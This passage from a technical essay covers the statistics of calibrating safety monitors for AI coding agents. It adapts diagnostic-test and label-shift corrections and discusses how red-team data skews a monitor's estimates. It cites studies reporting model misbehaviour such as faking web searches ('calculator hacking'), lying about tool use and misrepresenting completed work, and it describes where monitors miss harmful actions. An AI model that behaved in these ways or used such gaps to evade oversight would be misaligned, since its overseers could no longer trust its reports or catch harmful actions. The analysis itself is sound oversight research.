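The clinic resembles an enriched set. Doctors had referred the women there because of abnormalities on earlier smears, so those without disease were hard negatives. Combining the clinic's likelihood ratio with the correct prevalence for screening would give a woman with a positive smear a 12% chance of disease, but the true figure in the screening group was 41%.

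Part of the gap arose because the people reading the smears normally knew each woman's history. When pathologists read the same slides without the histories, the likelihood ratios were 9.0 in screening and 3.9 in the clinic. In Elie and Coste's statistical model, the remaining variation was then explained by age and infection with human papillomavirus, the cause of cervical cancer, and no longer by the setting. A language model that labels red-team transcripts could have a similar bias if it can detect that they come from a red team.

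Elie and Coste reserve the term "spectrum bias" for cases where the likelihood ratio changes, because sensitivity and specificity can both change without affecting it. Likewise, a change in a monitor's recall does not affect the corrected probability that a flagged case is harmful if the false-positive rate changes by the same factor.

Changing the mix of harmful cases can by itself make a large difference to the share a classifier detects. *Sensitivity is not an intrinsic property of a diagnostic test* (Lunet, Peleteiro and colleagues, 2009) compared microscopy with a DNA test for the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* in patients with indigestion in Portugal and Mozambique. Microscopy found 100 of 104 infections in Portugal (96%) but only 63 of 95 in Mozambique (66%), although the same pathologists examined both sets of samples by the same protocol. Infection was almost equally common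 in the two groups, at 98% and 93%, so the base rate can't explain the gap.

A likelier cause is that infections in Mozambique were milder. Among infections that both methods detected, 21% in Mozambique had a low density of bacteria, compared with 5% in Portugal. That comparison leaves out the infections that microscopy missed, which may well have been even milder. The two countries' laboratories also prepared the DNA samples differently, but Lunet and colleagues argue that any infections the DNA test missed in Mozambique would mean the true gap is larger than the measured one.

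Spectrum effects are not always large. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses in which only about one in three showed a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled nine studies of a rapid DNA test and found a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 100%. When they excluded the four studies that compared patients with a separate control group, the design most likely to overstate a test's accuracy, sensitivity was 80% and specificity was 99%.

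Ye and colleagues conclude that the design made no material difference, which is reasonable for a clinic where half the patients tested may have the disease. However, the 95% interval for specificity without the four studies ran from 96% to 100%, so the false-positive rate could be from 0% to 4%. At the coding agent's base rate, a monitor with a false-positive rate in that range could be excellent or useless. The definition of a true case mattered far more than the design. When the researchers counted only infections that grew in a laboratory culture, sensitivity rose to 94% and specificity fell to 62%.

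### What searching for abuse did to the data

Research on abusive language offers a closer parallel to red-teaming, because abuse is rare and researchers have to search for it. Wiegand and colleagues compared six collections. Three began as random samples whose creators then raised the share of abuse, for example by adding posts from blocked users. The other three came from searches for topics or words that tend to attract abuse. Wiegand and colleagues measured how much of the abuse was explicit, meaning it contained a word from a list of abusive terms, and trained the same type of classifier on each collection.

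| Source | How the creators selected posts | Abusive posts | Explicit share of abuse | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Boosted random sample | 10% | 77% | 88 |
| Twitter | Boosted random sample | 14% | 76% | 87 |
| Mixed | Boosted random sample | 32% | 65% | 83 |
| Mixed | Focused search | 14% | 51% | 72 |
| Twitter | Focused search | 35% | 44% | 81 |
| Facebook | Focused search | 58% | 33% | 70 |

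Two of the collections have almost the same enriched share, 14%, but explicit insults make up 76% of the abuse in one and 51% in the other. A prior correction would treat them identically for a given deployment base rate.

F1 is surprisingly high on the Twitter collection with the football tweets, which came from a focused search, given its low share of explicit abuse. Much of that score came from quirks of the collection. Removing 25 topic words, such as "commentator" and "sport", lowered F1 from 80 to 75. Two accounts had written over 70% of the sexist tweets and a single account 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising an author's style. A small red team creates the same risk. When Wiegand and colleagues tested the classifier on the other five collections, its F1 was between 53 and 62. By contrast, classifiers trained on the first two collections in the table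 scored about 85 on each other's data, though only 60 to 66 on the three focused collections.

In these comparisons, the selection method and the website vary together. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, separated the two by drawing both types of sample from a single source. On Wikipedia comments, the F1 for abusive posts was 66 with random samples of the boosted collection and 52 with samples chosen by topic. On comments from news sites, the scores were 34 and 29 respectively. Selecting by topic made abuse harder to detect, but the source made a bigger difference. The breadth of the topic also mattered. Selecting only news comments that mentioned "Trump" gave an F1 of 39, higher than the random sample's 34.

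*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) compared three collections that distinguish abuse from merely offensive language. The more a collection relied on keywords such as slurs, the smaller its abusive class was relative to its offensive one, because abuse often contains no swear words. Topic searches brought in more veiled abuse, while keyword searches brought in more crude language that wasn't abuse. We therefore can't tell which way a set's mix has shifted just from knowing that it was enriched.

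*NaijaHate* (2024) found that 0.16% of Nigerian tweets were hateful, compared with 31% of posts in English research collections. In *HateDay*, hate speech detectors had an average precision (precision averaged over all levels of recall) of 9% on random tweets, compared with 40% on research collections and 87% on a suite of hand-designed test cases. Much of that drop would have happened even if the mix of hateful content had stayed the same, because average precision falls with the base rate.

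Tonneau and colleagues found that political hate was more common in real tweets than in research collections for two-thirds of the 12 languages and countries, and that it made up 66% of all hate in German. The best detector missed political hate disproportionately often in ten of the 12. Detectors did better where the mix of targets of hate in the research collections was closer to that in real tweets (a correlation of 0.76). Their performance was not significantly related to the amount of labelled data.

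That correlation supports the idea that a collection's mix matters more than its size, but it is based on 12 data points, some with very few hateful tweets (the Kenyan sample had 31). The detectors did best in India, which had both a good match of targets and the highest rate of hate, so the base rate may explain some of the correlation.

### How red-teamers choose harms

Red-teamers have little reason to reproduce the mix of harms found in deployment, and the available evidence suggests that they seldom try. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or use red-teaming data for language models. Ten reused existing data, including the harm categories someone else had chosen. Some had picked a data set because earlier papers used it, which made results comparable, or because little else was available.

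Other choices depended on a researcher's view of severity. One interviewee included mostly requests for illegal advice and few for fake news about celebrities, which they considered less serious. Another, building a data set about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and to people in the United States. These are sensible ways to decide what to test, but they make ρ_k depend on severity and familiarity, while π_k depends on how often each harm happens.

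Twenty of the 22 interviewees thought of red-teaming as a search for prompts that succeed, and judged it by success rate, coverage and diversity. Such a search tends to fill a data set with whatever harm is easiest to elicit. The data can also be less diverse than it looks. One interviewee who used BeaverTails, a popular collection of harmful questions, found that many entries reworded the same harmful action.

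Nineteen of the 22 interviewees worked only with single prompts and responses. For an agent, that would leave out harms that develop over a long session, so ρ_k would be zero for those kinds of harm. None of the 22 had red-teamed with experts from outside computer science, so they may also have overlooked harms that a lawyer or a database administrator would have thought of.

The interviews are weaker evidence about coding agents because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues excluded projects on security exploits and code generation, and interviewed only three people from industry. A company's red team can read the company's incident reports, but most academics can't.

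A larger review of 76 red-teaming papers, *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. Fifty-three reused an existing list of harms, 19 used none and four proposed their own. The most reused data set was AdvBench, whose prompts Kaur found to be unlike real queries.

Wan and colleagues also showed that the choice of labeling tool can change the mix of harms. They compared the labels of eight automated judges with those of one human annotator on the same responses to AdvBench prompts. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 responses the annotator labeled harmful. Of those 35, 23 answered requests for misinformation, a category the tool doesn't have. If evaluators used it to label an enriched set, they would record those answers as benign, and a monitor trained on the set would learn to classify misinformation as harmless.

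## Correcting each kind of harm separately

If the red team's mix of harms differs from the real one, a monitor can still give usable probabilities, but it has to output a probability for each kind of harm instead of a single total. Developers can then correct each probability by its own factor. They need a base rate for every kind of harm to do this, and these rates are much harder to measure than one overall rate.

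### One weight per kind

The developers train the monitor to output a probability for benign and for each kind of harm, and calibrate these probabilities on held-out enriched cases. They then apply the multiclass prior correction, using the factor π_k/ρ_k for benign actions and for each kind of harm. Harmful actions as a whole no longer need to look the same in the enriched set and in deployment, as long as the actions within each kind do.

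In the example with 100 destructive commands and 900 credential leaks in the enriched set, suppose the agent copies a database to an outside server and then clears the original. The monitor thinks this is probably a leak:

| | Benign | Destructive | Leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor's probability | 1% | 19% | 80% |
| π_k/ρ_k | 2.0 | 0.0018 | 0.000022 |
| Product | 0.020 | 0.00034 | 0.000018 |
| Corrected probability | 98.2% | 1.7% | 0.09% |

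After correcting each kind of harm separately, the total probability of harm is 1.8%. A single correction to the prior would turn the combined score of 0.99 into 1.0%, just under the blocking threshold, so the monitor would let the command through. The separate corrections also change the most likely kind of harm from a leak to destruction.

Because the weight for destructive commands is 81 times the weight for leaks, the monitor must distinguish the two accurately. An action that scores 0.999 and could only be a leak has a 1.1% probability of being harmful. If there is a 2% chance that the harm is destructive, the probability of harm rises to 2.8%. A monitor that rounds this 2% down to zero would underestimate the probability of harm by a factor of 2.6, even if its total score were perfect.

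The base rates are the larger problem. A random audit of 30,000 actions would find 2.7 destructive commands and 0.3 leaks on average. About three-quarters of such audits would find no leaks. Those audits could rule out only leak rates above 100 per million, which is ten times the true rate. To find ten leaks, reviewers would have to label about a million random actions. Sampling flagged actions at a higher rate would help, as long as the monitor flags each kind of harm.

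Unlabelled traffic can in principle supply the rates, since the deployment scores are a mixture of the scores for each kind. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) explains that this works only if the class distributions are linearly independent, meaning no class's distribution is a weighted combination of the others.

### Bounds when the rates are uncertain

Evaluators who don't know the rates can still limit the error. The right multiplier for an action's odds is ρ_0/π_0 times an average of π_k/ρ_k over the kinds of harm it might be, and an average can't lie outside the range of the numbers that go into it. So for every action

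(ρ_0/π_0) × smallest π_k/ρ_k ≤ multiplier ≤ (ρ_0/π_0) × largest π_k/ρ_k

If each π_k has a plausible range, the evaluators use the lowest plausible value on the left and the highest on the right. When the monitor reports a probability for each kind of harm, they can calculate a narrower range for each action by using that action's probabilities as weights to average the lower limits and the upper limits separately.

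Suppose an audit has established that 100 actions per million are harmful, and incident reports suggest that destructive commands make up between 50% and 95% of these. The table gives the probability of harm for an action that scores 0.999.

| What the evaluators know | Destructive command | Credential leak |
|---|---|---|
| The rate of each kind | 47% | 1.1% |
| The total, and that 50% to 95% is destructive | 33% to 49% | 0.6% to 5.3% |
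| Only the total | 0% to 50% | 0% to 10% |
| Only the total, with a single prior correction | 9.1% | 9.1% |

Even though the evaluators know the harm mix only roughly, they can rule out the 9.1% that the single correction gave for both kinds. The monitor should block the destructive command, because its whole range is above the 1% threshold for blocking. The range for the leak includes 1%, so a better estimate of the leak rate is worth getting. If the monitor didn't report the kind of harm, the range for any action with this score would be 0.6% to 49%.

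The bounds cover only the kinds of harm in the enriched set, not those that the red team never produced.

### Assumptions weaker than label shift

Researchers have proposed several assumptions that allow more change than label shift but still permit a correction.

| Assumption | What stays the same | What unlabelled traffic can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | How each class looks | The base rate |
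| Sparse joint shift | How each class looks within each group of cases | The harm rate within each group |
| Factorizable joint shift | The likelihood ratio of harm for each case, up to one constant | The constant, if the base rate is known |
| Fixed benign class | How benign cases look | How harmful cases look, if the base rate is known |

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) introduced sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few features may change together, but the other features keep the same distribution among cases with the same label and the same values of those few features. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, gives the example of an infection test whose accuracy differs between two populations overall but is the same in both for people of the same age group and gender. Elie and Coste's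 cervical smear data roughly fit this pattern once their model included age and papillomavirus infection.

The ordinary correction is applied within each group. Suppose all destructive commands delete data, no leaks do, and 2% of benign actions do. Among actions that delete data, the odds of harm are 100 to 20 in the enriched set and 90 to 19,998 in deployment. Dividing the deployment odds by the enriched odds gives a multiplier of 1/1,111, the same as the multiplier from the weight for destructive commands. Unlike weighting by kind, grouping also corrects for a changed mix of benign cases. If the evaluators had added 180 harmless deletions as hard negatives, the odds in the enriched set would be 100 to 200 and the multiplier would be 1/111. Applying that multiplier to a monitor calibrated on the new set would still give correct deployment probabilities.

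In *A generalized approach to label shift*, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2025) single out the part of sparse joint shift that matters for classification. They call it conditional probability shift, and it occurs when the harm rate within a group changes. If only the sizes of the groups change, the probability for each case stays the same and needs no correction. In their example, a disease affects 20% of younger and 40% of older people in the training data, but 10% and 50% in the new population. If the two age groups are the same size, the overall rate is 30% in both populations, so a prior correction would change nothing, even though every patient's probability has changed.

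Their method estimates the new rates by expectation-maximisation (EM). It replaces the single base rate with a regression that predicts the class from the grouping features. They tested it on the records of 33,166 intensive care patients, resampled to create a shift. In one test, 5% of each age group had chronic lung disease in the training data, but 75% of those over 60 had it in the new data. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall and one minus the false-positive rate, was 0.51 without correction, 0.63 with EM under label shift and 0.80 with the new method. When the rate among older patients rose only to 35%, the new method scored 0.61 and the best label-shift method 0.58. SEES, the estimator from the original work on sparse joint shift, scored 0.61 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, though it usually did slightly better than the new method when both used a neural network.

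These tests favour the new method, because Teisseyre and Mielniczuk created the shift along the same feature they gave the method. They leave for future work how to find the right features from data and what happens when the assumption is slightly wrong. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) also points out inconsistencies in the algorithms behind SEES that could keep them from finding the best solution. For an agent, developers would have to choose the groups from what they know about its failures.

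The harm rates in the tests were also at least 5%. Tasche shows that evaluators can estimate each group's harm rate by applying the confusion-matrix method within that group, but this leaves fewer cases for measuring each false-positive rate. The agent's enriched set has only 20 benign deletions. If the monitor's recall among deletions is 80% and its false-positive rate is 1%, the estimated harm rate has a standard error of at least 2.8 percentage points, compared with a true rate of 0.45%. Developers who want to correct by group should get the harm rates from an audit that samples each group.

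### One unknown constant

Factorizable joint shift combines label shift and covariate shift. *Domain Adaptation with Factorizable Joint Shift* (2022) defines it as a shift where the weight that converts the old distribution into the new one is a factor for the features times a factor for the label. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) describes it as a label shift followed by a covariate shift.

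An evaluation set can easily acquire this structure. For example, evaluators might sample flagged actions at ten times the rate of unflagged ones, label every sampled action, and then discard 99% of the benign ones. An action's chance of staying in the set is then the product of two factors, one that depends on how it looks and one that depends on its label. The corrected odds of harm are the enriched odds divided by 100, whatever the class shares.

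When nobody knows the selection factors, the corrected odds equal the ordinary prior-corrected odds multiplied by an unknown constant. Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, proves that with two classes, unlabelled deployment data can't determine both this constant and the base rate. For any base rate between 0 and 1, some constant makes the model fit the data perfectly. The original method for estimating the shift without labels tended to attribute all of it to the features, and its inventors had to divide the data into coarse cells to prevent this. Evaluators who know the base rate π can find the constant by choosing the value that makes the corrected probabilities average to π over deployment traffic.

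Multiplying by a constant doesn't correct for a changed harm mix, because destructive commands have to move up relative to leaks and a constant never changes how actions rank. In the example where all harmful actions scored 0.9, the prior correction already gave the right average, so the constant would be 1 and the probabilities would be as wrong as before.

### Keeping only the benign class fixed

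*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2020) assumes only that benign cases look the same in the training and test data. Harmful cases may differ in any way, and the test data may include kinds that never appeared in training. One example is spam, which changes quickly as spammers adapt, while ordinary email changes slowly.

Let f(x) be how often an action x occurs in deployment and f_0(x) how often it occurs among benign actions. Whatever the benign actions don't account for must be harmful:

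P(harmful | x) = 1 − (1 − π) × f_0(x)/f(x)

Hammoudeh and Lowd's two-step method uses known harmful cases, unlabelled data from the same source and unlabelled data from the new population. It first trains a classifier to estimate which of the unlabelled cases from the original source are benign, and weights them accordingly. It then trains a second classifier on these weighted cases and the new data. The method requires the class rates in both populations. If benign cases also change arbitrarily, the problem has no solution without further data or assumptions.

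For the agent, this could reveal unauthorised permission changes that the red team never thought of. Suppose there are 40 permission changes per million actions in deployment and 20 per million in a large sample of benign actions, so that half of those in deployment are harmful. With a million actions in each sample, the excess of 20 would have a standard error of about eight, so evaluators who knew to look at permission changes could detect it. But they would see the same excess if a new customer had started making 20 legitimate changes a week. When harm is this rare, ordinary changes in benign traffic are often larger than the excess caused by harmful actions.

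### Testing label shift without labels

*Quantification under prior probability shift* (2018) describes a test for label shift that needs no labels from deployment. If label shift holds, the distribution of deployment scores must be a mixture of the score distributions for known harmful and known benign cases. The test finds the best-fitting mixing share and rejects label shift if even that share fits badly. A good fit doesn't prove label shift, because other changes can also produce such a mixture.

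Lipton and colleagues compare a classifier's outputs on the old and new data to detect whether the class shares have changed. They assume label shift, although their test sometimes detects other kinds of change too. *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections* (2026) instead starts from a proposed correction and accumulates evidence on whether incoming data are consistent with it. Users can check the result at any time without making false conclusions more likely, but the test doesn't estimate the size of the shift.

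Tasche also suggests checking label shift by estimating the base rate separately for each group of cases and adding up the results. If label shift holds, it also holds within any group, so the total should match the estimate from all the traffic at once. A clear difference means that label shift does not hold.

All these tests work poorly when harm is rare. In the agent's traffic, harmful actions can change the cumulative distribution of scores by at most 0.0001. Even with a perfect description of benign scores, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on a million actions can only detect gaps of about 0.0014 or more. It would need about 185 million actions, more than three years of traffic, to detect a gap of 0.0001. The test would mostly detect changes in benign actions. No test on scores can detect a change in the mix of harms if destructive commands and leaks get the same scores.

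A few harmful actions found in a random sample can be enough to show that a single prior correction is wrong, even if they are too few to estimate the rate of each kind of harm. Suppose an audit of 30,000 actions finds three harmful ones, all destructive. If destructive commands made up 10% of harmful actions, as they do in the red team's set, the chance that all three would be destructive is one in a thousand. The sample has to be random because incident reports favour harms that people notice, and a deleted database is more noticeable than a copied password.

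### When the labels lack a class

Developers who correct each kind of harm separately also need the enriched set and the audit to use the same list of kinds. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* describes a case where the lists differed. The researchers trained a classifier on 958 patients whose tumours had been sorted into six subtypes, then applied it to 987 patients whose labels followed a standard with only five. The missing subtype, claudin-low, made up 9.5% of the training cases.

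EM estimated that 7.5% of the new patients had claudin-low tumours, although none could have that label. In another group of 266 patients, it estimated 7.2%. Accuracy on the larger group was 73.8% without any correction and 76.0% with EM. Excluding claudin-low from the possible answers raised accuracy to 79.7% without EM and to 80.7% when EM was applied afterward.

They also tried to detect missing classes automatically in 720 simulated groups of patients. The best of six detectors, a simple rule based on EM's estimates, correctly identified the exact set of missing classes for 55% of the groups, and it wrongly reported a missing class in 17 of the 120 groups that had them all. An earlier version of the analysis scored this rule much lower because it gave detectors no credit for correctly reporting that nothing was missing. The rule was nearly perfect when nothing else had changed, but its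 average F1 fell to 0.54 when the class shares changed and the features changed strongly. It almost always failed to detect when one of the two most common subtypes had become ten times rarer without disappearing.

The 7.5% may have been accurate, because the new patients' labels had no claudin-low category and so couldn't show whether any of them had such tumours. Evaluators of an agent can make the same mistake in an audit. If the reviewers' instructions have no category for permission changes, the measured rate will be zero however many there are, and correcting the monitor's probabilities with that zero will remove its warnings about them.

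### Predicting production rates from hard prompts

Williams and colleagues came closest to testing a separate correction for each kind of harm on a real system. They compared two ways of predicting how often a new OpenAI model would misbehave. One used the model's failure rate on real user prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The other took representative conversations with the previous model and had the new model write the next response.

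The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, from August 2025 to March 2026. It tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, nine of which also had hard prompts. The same grading model, with fixed instructions, labelled both the replayed responses and the real post-release ones.

Failure rates on hard prompts are far higher than rates in production, so the researchers fitted a separate line for each category:

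ln(production rate) = α × ln(hard-prompt failure rate) + β

If α is 1, the line multiplies every hard-prompt rate by the same factor, like a weight for one kind of harm. With other values of α, the factor changes with the failure rate. The researchers fitted each line to the three earlier models, which is very few points for two coefficients, and used it to predict the rate for GPT-5.4.

Replay was better than the hard prompts at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. Across the three model changes, there were 13 cases in which a category's production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay got the direction right in 12 of them and the hard prompts in seven. Three of the hard prompts' six errors were in extremism, where no model had failed on any hard prompt, so the test showed no change. Without that category, replay was right in nine cases out of ten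 and the hard prompts in seven. Over all 27 changes in rate, replay was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

Replay also predicted GPT-5.4's rates better than the fitted lines did in six of the nine categories. A test of the average difference gave a p-value of 0.047. Williams and colleagues had registered the test in advance, but they don't count the result as confirmatory because they found and corrected a mistake in the hard-prompt estimates after seeing the outcomes. The forecasts they had made before the model's release gave a p-value of 0.13.

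The fitted lines did better than this result suggests. In seven of the nine categories, their predictions were within a factor of 2.1 of the real rate. In the other two, they predicted far too few cases. They predicted 0.7 cases of non-violent wrongdoing per 100,000 responses, when the real rate was 11.4, and 0.1 cases of extremism, when it was 4.6. GPT-5.4 had not failed on any of the hard prompts in either category. Correcting each kind of harm separately can work reasonably well as long as the test produces some failures of that kind.

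Replay's average loss was slightly worse than that of the simplest forecast, which was that each category would stay at the previous model's rate, although replay was closer in 11 of 20 categories. It did better where rates had changed a lot, with the smaller error in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5 and in three of the other nine. For example, lying about the use of tools rose from 65 to 207 cases per 100,000, and replay had predicted 198. It did badly on fabricated facts, which rose from 268 to 322 when replay had predicted 127.

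The largest error was 21-fold, about twice the worst error in OpenAI's shorter account of the work. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. They have since corrected what they believe was the main cause.

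### How far hard prompts overstate each category

The study's figures also show how much the hard prompts overstated the failure rate in each category. The last two columns below give this as the failure rate on hard prompts divided by the production rate.

| Category | GPT-5.4 failures on hard prompts | GPT-5.4 production rate per 100,000 | Ratio for GPT-5.4 | Ratio for the three earlier models |
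|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,200 | 800 to 1,300 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 350 | 910 to 1,300 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 330 | 340 to 750 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 280 | 130 to 930 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 180 | 50 to 210 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 150 | 120 to 1,000 |
| Other sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 60 | 40 to 130 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0% | 11.4 | 0 | 370 to 690 |
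| Extremism | 0% | 4.6 | 0 | 0 |

Leaving out the two zeros, the ratio for violence is 20 times the ratio for sexual content. Even the best single conversion factor would therefore be wrong by a factor of 4.5 or more for at least one category. The categories are also in the wrong order on the hard prompts. GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on violence as on sexual content, but sexual content was eight times as common in production.

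The ratios also change between models. For hate, the ratio was about 1,000 for GPT-5 and 120 for GPT-5.2, so a weight measured on one model could be wrong by a factor of nearly nine two versions later. This weakens the assumption that each kind of harm keeps looking the same. Hard prompts come from the failures of earlier models, and a newer model may have learned to handle them without improving as much elsewhere. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, failures on hard prompts for non-violent wrongdoing fell from 7.7% to zero, while the production rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4.

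The ratios are rough because each divides a share of selected prompts by a share of all responses, and the graders may have used different standards. Each ratio also combines two effects, since the set contains a larger share of risky prompts than real traffic does and those prompts are harder than typical risky ones. A zero means only that the model didn't fail on these prompts. Some production rates are based on few cases. GPT-5's rate for sexual content involving minors was 2.4 per 100,000 in about 200,000 conversations, or roughly five cases.

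### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators usually can't get a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. For three GPT-5 models, predictions from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private traffic. The WildChat predictions were right about which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons, where guessing would be right in 50%.

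*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five models and 19 categories, and 95% of the predictions were within a factor of 11 of the production rate. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the old conversations at about the rate seen in production, although the models in those conversations had never done it. Because the categories' rates span four orders of magnitude, this is accurate enough to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to supply π for a prior correction.

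Sheahan and Carroll report that prediction errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely connected with agents, such as misrepresenting completed work, as in the other categories. A few extreme cases probably account for the 37, because the average error over all the misalignment categories, most of which are among those six, was a factor of 3.6. Larger errors in these categories are still plausible, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two messages from the user, and 3% were just a greeting. WildChat would therefore be little help to someone outside the company who wanted to estimate π_k for a coding agent.

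Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 of the conversations. For the 11 models that Anthropic's auditing tool Petri had also scored, their ranking was almost identical to Petri's (a correlation of 0.97). This is surprising, because Petri generates artificial scenarios designed to provoke severe misbehaviour. They suggest that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common failures, such as agreeing too readily to a request. If so, a good overall ranking on red-team scenarios would be weak evidence of how often the severe kinds of harm occur.

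### What representative traffic can't reach

Replay can find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. An automated audit of replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. For GPT-5.4, the researchers audited about 700,000 real conversations and found no new kind of misbehaviour. They take this as evidence that no such kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of responses, which assumes that the audit detects any kind that appears at least ten times and that at most ten new kinds exist. The agent's unauthorised permission changes, at 0.002% of actions, would fall just below that limit.

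A traffic sample also represents only the traffic that evaluators are allowed to use. OpenAI's sample left out business customers, API users, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and the coding product Codex. If people with harmful plans prefer temporary chats, the measured rate of misuse will be too low, and a larger sample of the same traffic won't correct the error.

Agents are harder to evaluate because their actions change files and services, so evaluators can't test an unreleased model's destructive actions on live systems. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the results of commands, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When GPT-5.4 was shown a real session and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose wrongly 11.6% of the time with the basic simulation. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing,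 after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past results and read-only access to network services. However, the simulator was also GPT-5.4, so the judge may have overlooked the kinds of errors that the simulator made.

Replayed sessions can't cover an ability that the agent didn't have when they were recorded. If the developers now let the coding agent pay invoices, no past session will contain a payment, so replays can't give a rate for fraudulent ones. A red team can still find out how the agent might be tricked into paying a false invoice and how many such payments the monitor catches. But until the feature has real users, π_k for fraudulent payments is a guess, and the developers should publish the monitor's probabilities for several values of π_k.
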